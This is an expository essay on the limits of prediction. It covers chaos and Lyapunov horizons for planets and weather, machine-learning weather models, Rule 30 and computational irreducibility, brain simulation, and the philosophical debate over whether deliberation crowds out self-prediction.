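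Krumm and Müller argue that the speed of a prediction can't affect whether the person it predicts is free. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who chooses each morning from thousands of possible breakfasts. One night, experimenters scan him and his apartment perfectly, then lock a computer in a safe to simulate them. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can show John afterwards that the computer worked out his choice before he made it. If it is slow, they can open the safe a week later and show him the same result. Krumm and Müller don't say whether John is free, but they think the answer must be the same in both cases, since either way the computer worked out his breakfast from his state the night before.

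In their view, the important question is whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife to get the breakfast right. If every successful prediction has to contain a counterpart of those thoughts, however long the prediction takes, we can reasonably call the thoughts the source of the omelette. If a shortcut that leaves them out predicts just as well, John has some reason to worry. Krumm and Müller conjecture that most programs have no such shortcut, but they haven't proved it. By this standard, Lloyd's lunch orders look doubtful as free choices, since his wife could predict them without reproducing any of his thoughts about the menu, though most people would still say that he ordered freely.

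## Chaotic planets, weather and a cellular automaton

The experimenters who simulated John Smith's breakfast started from a perfect scan, but real measurements always contain some error. In a chaotic system, even a tiny error soon ruins the forecast. How soon depends on how large the initial error is, how fast it grows, and how much error the forecaster can tolerate.

### Why better data add so little time

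A simple rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops whatever is in front of the decimal point. Applied repeatedly to 0.314159…, it gives 0.14159…, then 0.4159…, then 0.159…. Each step moves every digit one place to the left, so somebody who knows only the first six digits can state the leading digit now and for the next five steps, but not after that. The rule is deterministic, yet two starting numbers that differ by a millionth differ by a tenth after five steps. This rapid growth of small differences is called *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*, and it is the main feature of chaos.

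In most chaotic systems errors grow less evenly, but while they are small they grow exponentially on average. An initial error ε becomes ε × e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent* and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time. The forecast is useful until its error reaches the tolerance Δ. Setting ε × e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

Measuring the initial state to one more decimal digit divides the error ε by ten, which adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times, to the prediction horizon. The twentieth digit adds as much time as the second but is far harder to measure.

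Exact data remove the limit. If the starting number is exactly 1/7, or 0.142857142857…, its digits repeat every six places. A million leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6, so the leading digit after a million steps is the same as after four, which is 5. The system is as chaotic as before, but anyone who knows the exact fraction can calculate the leading digit at any step without working through the earlier ones.

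### The planets

In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the inner solar system is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) illustrates this with an error of 15 metres in the Earth's initial position, which grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres in 100 million.

These figures agree with each other. If the error grows tenfold every 10 million years, it grows by a factor of 10¹⁰ in 100 million years, and 15 metres becomes 150 million kilometres, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. This implies a Lyapunov time of 4.3 million years. With a Lyapunov time of exactly 5 million years, the error would be 111 metres after 10 million years and only 7.3 million kilometres after 100 million. It would still reach 150 million kilometres after 115 million years, so the prediction horizon hardly changes.

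Better measurements hardly change it either. If astronomers knew the Earth's position to within the width of an atom, about a hundred billion times more precisely than 15 metres, the horizon would move from 100 million years to 210 million, because the error grows tenfold every 10 million years.

Over a thousand years, though, an error with a Lyapunov time of 5 million years grows by only about 0.02%, which is why astronomers can predict the planets so well. The horizon also depends on the question. *Surfing on the Edge* (2007) calls the solar system practically stable, even though nobody can predict the planets' exact positions in their orbits beyond a few tens of Lyapunov times. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran about 2,500 simulations of the next five billion years from slightly different starting positions. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could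 hit Venus or the Sun. So a forecaster can estimate the probability that Mercury's orbit will survive without knowing where Mercury will be.

Estimating λ can be difficult too. According to *Surfing on the Edge*, a 1992 simulation of the giant planets alone gave Lyapunov times between 7 and 20 million years, depending on the simulation's time step.

### Lorenz and the two-week limit

Around 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout. The printout gave three decimals, while the computer had been using six, so he typed 0.506 instead of 0.506127. Within a couple of simulated months, the new weather looked nothing like the old. In 1963 he published a much simpler system with the same property, a model of a fluid heated from below:

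- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x describes how fast the fluid circulates, and y and z describe temperature differences in it. The solutions never settle down or repeat, and nearby ones separate with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.9. Changing the number 28, which represents the strength of the heating, can make the motion steady or periodic. The equations are only a crude approximation even to convection, according to lecture notes from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste.

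In this system, as with the planets, each extra digit of precision in the data extends the forecast by a fixed amount of time, so good enough data would allow a forecast of any length. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that the atmosphere is harder to predict. He argued that in some deterministic fluids, small errors ruin the forecast after a finite time that no improvement in the data can extend, which makes these fluids "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

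This can happen because small eddies change faster than large ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that errors in weather systems 1,000 kilometres across take eight days to ruin a forecast. Errors in systems half that size take four days to spread to the 1,000-kilometre scale, errors in systems half as large again take two days to spread to the 500-kilometre scale, and so on. Measuring ever smaller eddies then extends the forecast from 8 days to 12, 14 and 15, but never beyond 16. (In real air, friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the series eventually stops. By then the next term would be far too small to matter.)

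The two-week figure predates this argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report led by Jule Charney, which found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days and extrapolated from that. Later physics-based simulations put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics.

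The simple formula predicts larger gains from better data. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) gives Lyapunov exponents of 0.2 to 0.4 per day for atmospheric models, so data ten times more accurate should extend the forecast by 6 to 12 days, and data a hundred times more accurate should extend it by twice that. If Lorenz was right about small eddies, the second tenfold improvement would add much less than the first.

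Lorenz also tried to measure error growth in the real atmosphere. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) describes how he looked for pairs of similar past weather patterns and tracked how they diverged, expecting very similar pairs to separate at a faster rate than moderately similar ones. But the atmosphere can vary in so many ways that close matches are extremely rare. Most of the evidence for the two-week limit therefore comes from theory and simulations.

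### Weather models that learned from data

Since about 2022, programs trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten physics-based forecasts, which allows a new test of the limit. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times.

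The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in weather data, and they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim tuned the starting state to fit 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed above a standard threshold for useful skill until day 27.5. They concluded that some starting states give good forecasts far beyond two weeks, and that rapid small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

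Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required data on the following month's weather. With this method, it is also hard to tell whether an adjusted starting state is more accurate or just cancels GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

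Their follow-up makes the second explanation look more important. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tuned the model instead of the starting state for 36 dates in 2017. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by tuning the starting state. Since either kind of correction fits the weather about equally well, a good fit doesn't show that the corrected starting state is closer to the truth. They then accepted only those changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Used alone, these changes reduced GraphCast's error by only 31%. Vonich and Hakim write that possible overfitting "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day result.

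Learned models also respond to tiny errors differently from physics-based ones. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, published in June 2026, Selz and Craig ran six learned models from five versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a physics-based model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, such differences grow quickly in storms and then spread to larger scales. None of the six reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early growth, and in others the growth came from numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared on a different type of processor.

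In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four weather models that produce a range of possible forecasts, running each model 50 times from the same date. Uncertainty moved to larger scales over five days, as it should, but the models did not reproduce its rapid early growth at small scales. The evidence for this failure comes mainly from NeuralGCM, because the other three models started with the maximum possible uncertainty at a scale of about 400 kilometres.

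Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that both the accuracy and the missing butterfly effect arise because the training data leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a mathematical toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In a network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the toy atmosphere itself. Networks trained on the full data showed realistic error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. A network can learn the average effect of small eddies from coarse data without also learning how errors in those eddies spread.

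Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days, though the one-hour version's errors grew more like those in a physics-based model. This comparison is less clean than the one in the toy atmosphere, because the one-hour version has to take 24 times as many steps, and each step adds some error.

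These results make it risky to infer the atmosphere's predictability from how a learned model behaves. Slow error growth in a model doesn't make its forecasts correct. A model that always predicted the seasonal average would have no error growth. On current evidence, the two-week limit is still a reasonable estimate for detailed forecasts, but nobody has measured it directly or proved it for the real atmosphere.

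### Exact data and no known shortcut

A forecaster can also have perfect data and still find no quick way to use them. The standard example is an *elementary cellular automaton*, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. All the cells change at once, and a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Each rule's number comes from reading its eight outputs as a binary number:

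| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If Rule 30 starts with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, its first six rows are:

```
     1
    111
   11001
  1101111
 110010001
11011110111
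```

The left edge soon becomes regular, but the middle column, which starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, looks random as far as anyone has followed it. The starting row is known exactly, so there is no measurement error. But the obvious way to find the middle cell of row n is to work out the rows before it, and the number of cells to calculate grows roughly as n².

Stephen Wolfram, who studied these automata in the 1980s, called such processes *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method finds the outcome with substantially less work than running the process. He claimed that this is typical of systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that nearly all such systems are equally sophisticated computers, and that a predictor, being another such system, can't reach the outcome faster than the system it is predicting.

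This argument isn't a proof, because two machines that can compute the same things may take very different amounts of time to do so, as with the two ways of adding up a trillion numbers. The time hierarchy argument proves that some computations have no large shortcut, but it doesn't show that Rule 30 is one of them.

Much less has been proved about Rule 30 than its reputation suggests. In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether 0 and 1 are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the column's nth cell always takes at least about n steps. Running the rule directly takes about n² steps, so a yes to the last question would still allow a shortcut that takes about n. Even this fairly weak form of irreducibility was an open problem.

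Erica Jen proved in the 1980s that no two neighbouring columns can both eventually repeat. Under Rule 30, a cell's new value differs from its left neighbour's old value exactly when the cell or its right neighbour was 1. Two neighbouring columns therefore determine the column to their left. If both repeat from some row onward, every column to their left must also repeat from that row, with the same period. But a column far enough to the left contains only zeros for a whole period after that row, so it would have to stay 0 forever. This is impossible because the left edge of the pattern eventually reaches every column and puts a 1 in it. The proof doesn't settle whether the middle column repeats on its own.

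Matthew Cook proved a much stronger theorem about Rule 110. It is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. So no program can answer every question about whether a given pattern will ever appear. Universality doesn't make every row hard to predict, since a row of zeros stays a row of zeros. It also doesn't show that Rule 110 is irreducible. Rule 110 may take many more steps than the Turing machine it imitates, and simulating that machine directly would then be a shortcut.

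### Predicting the large scale

A process with no shortcut to its details may still have a shortcut to a coarser description. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such shortcuts in all 256 elementary automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, gave each block a single label, and checked whether the labels after N steps depended only on the earlier labels. When they do, the labels form a simpler automaton that can be run without the details. A rough model had to meet the same condition to predict its own later states without error.

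Rule 146 shows how this works. From a random start, it produces an irregular pattern full of triangles. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block "full" if it is 111 and "not full" otherwise. The rule's table shows that three neighbouring cells can all be 1 after a step only if they and the cell on each side were all 1 before it. So after three steps, a block is full only if it and both neighbouring blocks were full before. This gives a formula for later times, in which a block is full after 3n steps if and only if it and the n blocks on each side were full at the start.

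Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules, using blocks of up to four cells. Rule 110 was one of the 240, even though it is universal. They found none for Rule 30, although larger blocks might work.

The coarse predictions can be very uninformative. In Rule 146, only one block in eight is full at a random start, and soon almost none are, so the formula nearly always predicts "not full". In Rule 110, the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row, as one can check from the table. If we label blocks of five cells by whether they contain this pattern, we can forecast the labels perfectly for all future time, but the forecast is always "no". A coarse description therefore may not answer the question somebody wants to ask.

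Climate forecasts answer questions people care about. Lorenz (1975) explained that if we can't tell from observations which of several similar states is the true one, we can't say which of the later states will follow. He contrasted forecasts that depend on the initial state with forecasts of how the statistics of the weather respond to changes in outside conditions. Nobody can say in January whether it will rain in Munich on 14 July, but we can safely predict that July will be warmer, because this depends on the Earth's tilt and not on the details of January's weather.

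Climate models are only approximate, unlike the coarse rules for automata, because small-scale processes affect the averages. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that learned climate models may miss important physics because researchers often train them on coarse data, which leaves out these processes.

### Measuring and copying a brain

Whether these limits apply to a person depends partly on what happens to small differences in her brain. In an experiment on anaesthetised rats, reported in 2010, Michael London and colleagues made single neurons in the cortex fire one extra time. They estimated that one extra spike in a neuron caused about 28 more in the neurons it connected to, so differences of this kind should spread quickly. London and colleagues inferred that the cortex must mostly use firing rates, which average over many spikes, because the exact timing of individual spikes would be too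 unreliable.

This is evidence that brain activity amplifies small differences, but only weak evidence that those differences change choices. Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht found in 2008 that rats responded slightly more often when the experimenters stimulated a single neuron in their cortex, but the rats had been trained to respond to cortical stimulation. To show that one spike changed an ordinary human decision, an experimenter would have to run the same brain twice from the same state, with and without the spike, which nobody can do.

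The answer probably varies with the decision. If a diner is almost evenly torn between two dishes, a small difference in her brain could change her choice. If she hates one of them, even many stray spikes should not change it. Lloyd's lunch orders were probably of this second kind, since his wife could always predict them.

The horizon for forecasting every spike could be extremely short. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a simulated brain grew tenfold every 100 milliseconds. Ten extra digits of precision in every measurement would then extend the forecast by only one second. The simulation that John Smith's experimenters locked in the safe would stop matching his individual spikes long before morning. It might still correctly predict what he chose for breakfast if that choice depended on stable preferences.

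Existing methods can't measure a human brain anywhere near that well. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, containing about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The data took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger than the sample. They made the map from thousands of thin slices of preserved tissue, so it shows how the cells were connected but not what they were doing at any moment. A simulation would also need the connection strengths, voltages and chemical concentrations at its starting time.

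The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has asked whether anyone could copy a brain, without destroying it, accurately enough to predict what its owner will do. Quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown quantum state exactly. This limit would matter if people's choices depended on quantum details of their brains, but it's not known whether they do.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) discusses a famous puzzle in which a predictor examines people and predicts which of two options they will choose. Neal argues that a predictor could do fairly well today by using statistical patterns in people's characteristics and histories, but that near-perfect predictions would require simulating their thoughts. He says this is beyond present technology and perhaps any possible technology.

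### Why a saved program is different

A program running on a computer doesn't have this measurement problem. Its state is a finite string of bits, which can be copied exactly. The hardware also suppresses small errors instead of amplifying them. If a circuit counts any voltage above half a volt as a 1, then 0.9 volts and 1.1 volts have the same effect, and the next circuit restores a clean signal.

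Suppose the noon program chooses its digit with a random number generator. Most generators are deterministic programs that calculate a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called the *seed*. Anyone who saves the program's state, including the seed, can run it again and get the same digit. This works even if the program simulates chaotic weather. Changing one digit of the starting data would completely change the simulated weather, but an exact copy starts from the same data.

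Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. If many processors share the work and finish in a different order each time, two runs can differ slightly, and a chaotic calculation will amplify the difference. To run identically, the copy therefore needs the same order of operations as well as the same code, data and inputs.

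An exact copy supplies the data for a prediction but doesn't shorten the calculation. If the noon digit is a distant cell in Rule 30's middle column, the predictor still has to compute that cell before noon.

### Joining chaos to undecidability

Chaos in a system doesn't prove that the system can't predict itself, nor does a self-reference theorem show that a system is chaotic. Holton's box has only two lamps, and its predictor fails without any growing error. Wolpert's theorems hold even in small finite universes where every measurement is exact. The rule that shifts decimal digits is chaotic, but it doesn't react to predictions, and anyone who knows that the starting number is 1/7 can predict it forever. A real agent can face limits from both chaos and self-reference.

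Two papers from 2025 try to connect them more closely. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, starts with the horizon formula and considers an agent that tries to compute how far ahead it can predict. He claims that no consistent reasoning system can compute this horizon for every deterministic environment with a positive Lyapunov exponent, and supports the claim with the halting problem and Gödel's theorem.

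Ganguly only sketches a proof, and the sketch leaves out the crucial step. To show that a problem is as hard as the halting problem, he would have to explain how an answer to it would reveal whether any given program stops. He writes only that the two are related. He also uses Gödel's theorem to suggest that the claim "the error always stays within the tolerance" may be true but unprovable. But by his own inequality, the error in a chaotic system exceeds the tolerance after the time T, so the claim is false for any longer period.

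A general claim like Ganguly's may still be correct if the environments can include arbitrary computers. Suppose a lamp stays off until some program stops, and then starts flashing in a way the agent can't predict. The agent can't always work out how long its forecasts of the lamp will stay correct, because it would have to know when, if ever, the program stops. But that difficulty comes from the program and doesn't depend on chaos. For a particular chaotic system, an agent that knows λ, its measurement error and its tolerance can estimate its horizon from the formula, as Laskar did for the planets.

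In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims that every autonomous system is unpredictable from outside, because some questions about its behaviour are undecidable. He calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states, generates actions partly from its internal logic, and can read from and write to its environment. He argues that an autonomous agent that can achieve arbitrary goals must be able to carry out any computation, using its environment as a Turing machine uses its tape.

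The argument depends mostly on the phrase "arbitrary goals". One such goal is to imitate a universal Turing machine, so an agent that can achieve every goal can do that by assumption. The three conditions alone don't imply this ability. A robot that counts to ten and then presses a lift button satisfies all three and is easy to predict. Even for a universal agent, the undecidable questions are ones without a deadline, like the halting problem.

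Azadi also treats the irreducibility of Rule 110 as established, but Cook proved only that the rule is universal. Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long as the process's running time. But the process itself is a program that does this, and its length stays the same however long it runs. The rule table for Rule 110 has eight entries whether it runs for ten steps or ten billion. By this definition, no process with an unlimited running time is irreducible, so the definition excludes the computations that Azadi uses to explain agency.

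## The person who predicts a choice she is still making

Measurement error and slow computation limit anybody who tries to predict an agent. Some philosophers think that a person who is still making up her mind faces a further limit, which doesn't apply to the people watching her. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to spend Saturday at the beach or in a museum. Her brother knows her habits and is 70% confident that she will choose the beach. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view Alice can't be 70% confident of this herself, or at least shouldn't be, while she is still deciding whether to go to the beach.

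Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, distinguishes two theses about a person who is making a choice. The weak thesis is that she doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she doesn't give them any probabilities at all. The weak thesis is fairly easy to accept, since somebody who is certain she will go to the museum seems to have nothing left to decide. Levi (2007), in *DELIBERATION DOES CROWD OUT PREDICTION*, adjusts the weak thesis slightly, requiring only that Alice regard each of her options as a serious possibility. He does this because an event can have probability 0 and still be possible. For example, a fair coin could land heads on every one of infinitely many tosses.

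The main dispute is about the strong thesis, which Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn both defended. Levi applies it only to the choice Alice is making now, so on Thursday, before she starts thinking about the weekend, she may be 70% confident that she will choose the beach.

### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi both connect credences with betting. If a bet pays £200 when it rains, and Alice is equally willing to buy or sell it for £90, her betting rate for rain is 90/200, and we can take her credence to be 0.45. Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails when the bet is about her own choice.

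Suppose a day at the museum is worth £8 to Alice and a day at the beach is worth £4. Somebody offers her a bet that costs £10 and pays £15 if she goes to the beach. Winning it would earn her £5, so the beach with the bet is worth £9, and she should take the bet and go to the beach. Another bet costs £4 and pays £6 on the same condition. Winning it would earn her only £2, so the beach with the bet is worth £6, and she should refuse the bet and go to the museum.

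In both bets, the price is two thirds of the payout. If the bets were on rain, she should take both if her credence in rain were above two thirds and refuse both if it were below. No credence explains why she takes one and refuses the other. Spohn concluded that her willingness to bet on her own act depends only on what she would gain, so she has no betting rate for it.

Rabinowicz points out that this works only if Alice is certain she will go to the beach once she has taken the £10 bet, since otherwise she might lose her £10. But if she is certain because she knows she always does what is best for her, she is predicting her own choice with certainty, which even the weak thesis rules out. He therefore repairs the argument by assuming only that the offer of the bet makes her more likely to go. That is enough, because her response to the offer then can't reveal the credence she had before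 it.

However, the repaired argument proves too much, because it also implies that she can have no credences about next month's choices. A large prize for going to the beach next month would make her more likely to go, too. If she forgot the bet as soon as she made it, it couldn't influence her later choice. But this doesn't help with a choice she makes at the same moment as the bet, since she has no time to forget.

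Levi's own argument treats the bet and the outing as a single choice. Suppose somebody offers Alice a bet that costs £P and pays £10 if she goes to the *museum*, which she already prefers. She now has four options:

| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 8 + (10 − P) | 8 |
| Beach | 4 − P | 4 |

If the price is £9.99, taking the bet and going to the museum is worth £8.01 to Alice, which is the best she can do. Taking the bet and going is also best at any other price below £10, so her betting rate for the museum is 1. If betting rates are credences, she must be certain that she will go to the museum. By the weak thesis, the beach is then not an option for her. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so the only options anybody has are the ones it would be rational to choose, and a theory of rational choice never has anything to rule out. Levi finds this unacceptable,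 and avoids it by denying that Alice has credences about her options.

Rabinowicz replies that Alice may be willing to choose a package without being willing to choose each part on its own. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, if Alice has any doubt that she will end up at the museum, paying £9.99 for a chance to win £10 is a bad deal. Levi answers that if the package is one of her options, she cannot have such doubts. If she has to evaluate the bet on its own, as a spectator would, she is no longer deliberating.

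Levi seems right about how the bet works while Alice is choosing, but this is a fact about bets, not about her credences. A warm thermometer heats a drop of water when we dip it in, so we can't use it to find out how cold the drop was, but the drop still had a temperature. Rabinowicz similarly concludes that credences aren't as closely tied to betting as Spohn and Levi assume. The decision theorist James M. Joyce made the same point against Levi in 2002, arguing that credences about one's own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent.

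Rabinowicz describes a bet that would measure Alice's credences about her own choice. She agrees to a price for a bet that pays £10 if she goes to the beach, before she learns whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Because she has no idea which is more likely, the agreement gives her no reason to prefer either outing. If her credence in the beach is 0.7, buying at £6 would gain her £1 on average, but selling at £6 would lose her £1. Only at £7 would she lose nothing on average whichever side she had to take, so a cautious person would agree only to that price, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain about which side of a bet they will have to take.

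### Whether the credence has any use

Spohn also argued, more simply, that people choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so there is no point in giving them probabilities for their acts. Levi accepts a version of this. He thinks a credence about her own act would be "a useless epiphenomenon" while Alice deliberates, but he doesn't think it would be contradictory.

A short calculation shows what they have in mind. Suppose that Alice enjoys the beach if it stays dry, which is worth 10 to her, and hates it in the rain, which is worth −20. The chance of rain is 20% whatever she does. Let q be her credence that she will go to the beach. The probability that she goes and it stays dry is then 0.8q, and the probability that she goes and it rains is 0.2q. To find the expected value of going, we weight each outcome by its probability and divide by the probability of going:

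(0.8q × 10 − 0.2q × 20) / q = 4q / q = 4

With a credence of 0.7, this is 2.8/0.7 = 4, and with a credence of 0.1, it is 0.4/0.1 = 4. Her credence in going to the beach therefore doesn't affect how good the beach looks compared with the museum, which is worth 8.

Joyce uses this result to defend such credences against the worry that Alice could treat "I will probably go to the beach" as a reason to go, which he considers a fallacy. Because her credence cancels out, standard decision theory doesn't count it as a reason. There are exceptions, such as the rebel in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, who likes to defy predictions, so the value of an outcome for him depends on what somebody predicted. The calculation fails if q is 0, since we can't divide by zero. But we don't need q if we start directly from the probability of rain given that she goes to the beach, as many philosophers do.

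So Spohn is right that in ordinary decisions these credences don't help to rank the options, but it doesn't follow that Alice has none. Rabinowicz asks why her Thursday credence of 70% should vanish when she starts deliberating on Friday, though she has learned nothing that counts against it. He adds that such a credence could help her decide what to think about. If she is very unlikely to choose a third option, such as visiting her aunt, and it doesn't look attractive, she doesn't need to consider it carefully.

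### What deliberation might really crowd out

Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the thesis altogether. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes several of his objections. When we deliberate, we are uncertain what we will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. If we had no credences about our own choices, we would also lack credences about other things that depend on them. For example, if Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he can't have a credence that she will worry. Finally, suppose someone knows a lot about a person's situation and has a credence about what that person will choose. It would be odd if she lost that credence on discovering that she is that person.

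Liu and Price reply that missing credences are common and harmless. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found important new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure. If deliberation is also a kind of updating, Alice is in the same position while she deliberates.

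This comparison shows that a credence can be out of date, but not that it must be absent. If Marple had to decide in the garden whether to lock the butler's door, 75% would be a better guide than nothing. Liu and Price accept that a model of her mind could keep the old figure with a warning attached, and they think whether to call it a credence is mostly a verbal dispute.

They defend a different thesis, based on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of *transparency*. If somebody asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. The question about your belief becomes a question about the weather. According to Moran, the question "What am I going to do?" likewise becomes "What should I do?" while you are deliberating.

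Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. On the first morning, the landlady asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by making a decision and the second by making a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast *today*. From the guest's point of view, the second question now just repeats the first.

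On Liu and Price's modified thesis, deliberation crowds out only one way of knowing what one will do, which is inferring it from evidence about oneself as an observer would. The guest may still have a credence about his order based on his deliberation so far, such as a tentative decision to have toast. A phone that predicts his order from his past orders doesn't refute the thesis, because it takes no responsibility for what he decides and so isn't part of the agent in Moran's sense. Liu and Price concede that the thesis fails if we count the guest and his phone as one agent.

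Vavova, in a comment on Hájek, also describes the thesis as one about whether it is rational to consider evidence about one's likely choice. This version is more plausible than the claim that Alice has no credence. If she answers "What shall I do on Saturday?" with "Probably the beach, going by past Saturdays", she hasn't made a decision. But she can look at her record for a moment and then go back to deliberating, and it's hard to see why she must forget what she found. The modified thesis is right about which question she has to answer to decide, but it doesn't show that she can't predict her choice while deliberating.

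### Death in Damascus

In some decisions, a person's credence about her own choice affects which option looks better. The best-known example comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. She can stay or travel to Aleppo overnight. Death has already predicted her choice and written down the city where he will wait. If she is in the other city, she survives. Suppose survival is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and Death's predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever city she chooses.

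| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| She stays in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

If she evaluates each city assuming she chooses it, as Alice did with the beach, each is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and her credence about which one she will choose again makes no difference. But under *causal decision theory*, she should consider only what her choice can cause. Her choice can't change what Death has already written, so she should first estimate where he will be and then compare the two cities. That estimate depends on what she thinks she will do. If her credence in going to Aleppo is p, the probability that Death waits there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p.

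| Her credence that she goes to Aleppo | Probability that Death waits in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 18% | 8.2 | 1.8 |

As soon as she thinks she will probably go to Aleppo, staying in Damascus looks much safer, and vice versa. If she always switches to whichever city looks better, she never makes up her mind. She is like the man on a diet, whose predictions about the cake always led him to do the opposite.

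In 1990, the philosopher Brian Skyrms described how such a person could deliberate in smaller steps. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) gives an example rule for these steps. She multiplies her credence in each act by the act's current value, then divides by the average value of her options, weighted by her credences. If she starts with 90% for Aleppo, the average is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 2.44, and her new credence is 0.9 × 1.8/2.44, or about 66%. The next steps take her to 54% and 51%, and she ends up at 50%, where both cities are equally good and she has no reason to change her credence. If the journey to Aleppo made going there worth 2 less, she would settle at 37.5% instead.

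So her deliberation ends with a credence, but she still hasn't chosen a city. In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius recommended that people who are deliberating allow for how their preferences will change as they learn what they are going to do. A strong version of this idea forbids any choice she knows she will regret as soon as she has made it, which rules out both cities. A weaker version forbids such a choice only if she has an alternative she wouldn't regret, so it rules out neither.

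Joyce thinks that causal decision theory tells a person how to evaluate her options at each moment. On his view, she should act on that evaluation only once it takes account of everything she knows about what her acts would cause, including what she has learned about her own inclinations. In the Damascus case, this happens only when her credence that she will go to Aleppo is 50%. The cities are then equally good, so she may pick either. But if she notices that she has picked Aleppo, her credence rises towards 100% and Damascus looks better again. The 50% credence is therefore stable only until she learns which city she has picked.

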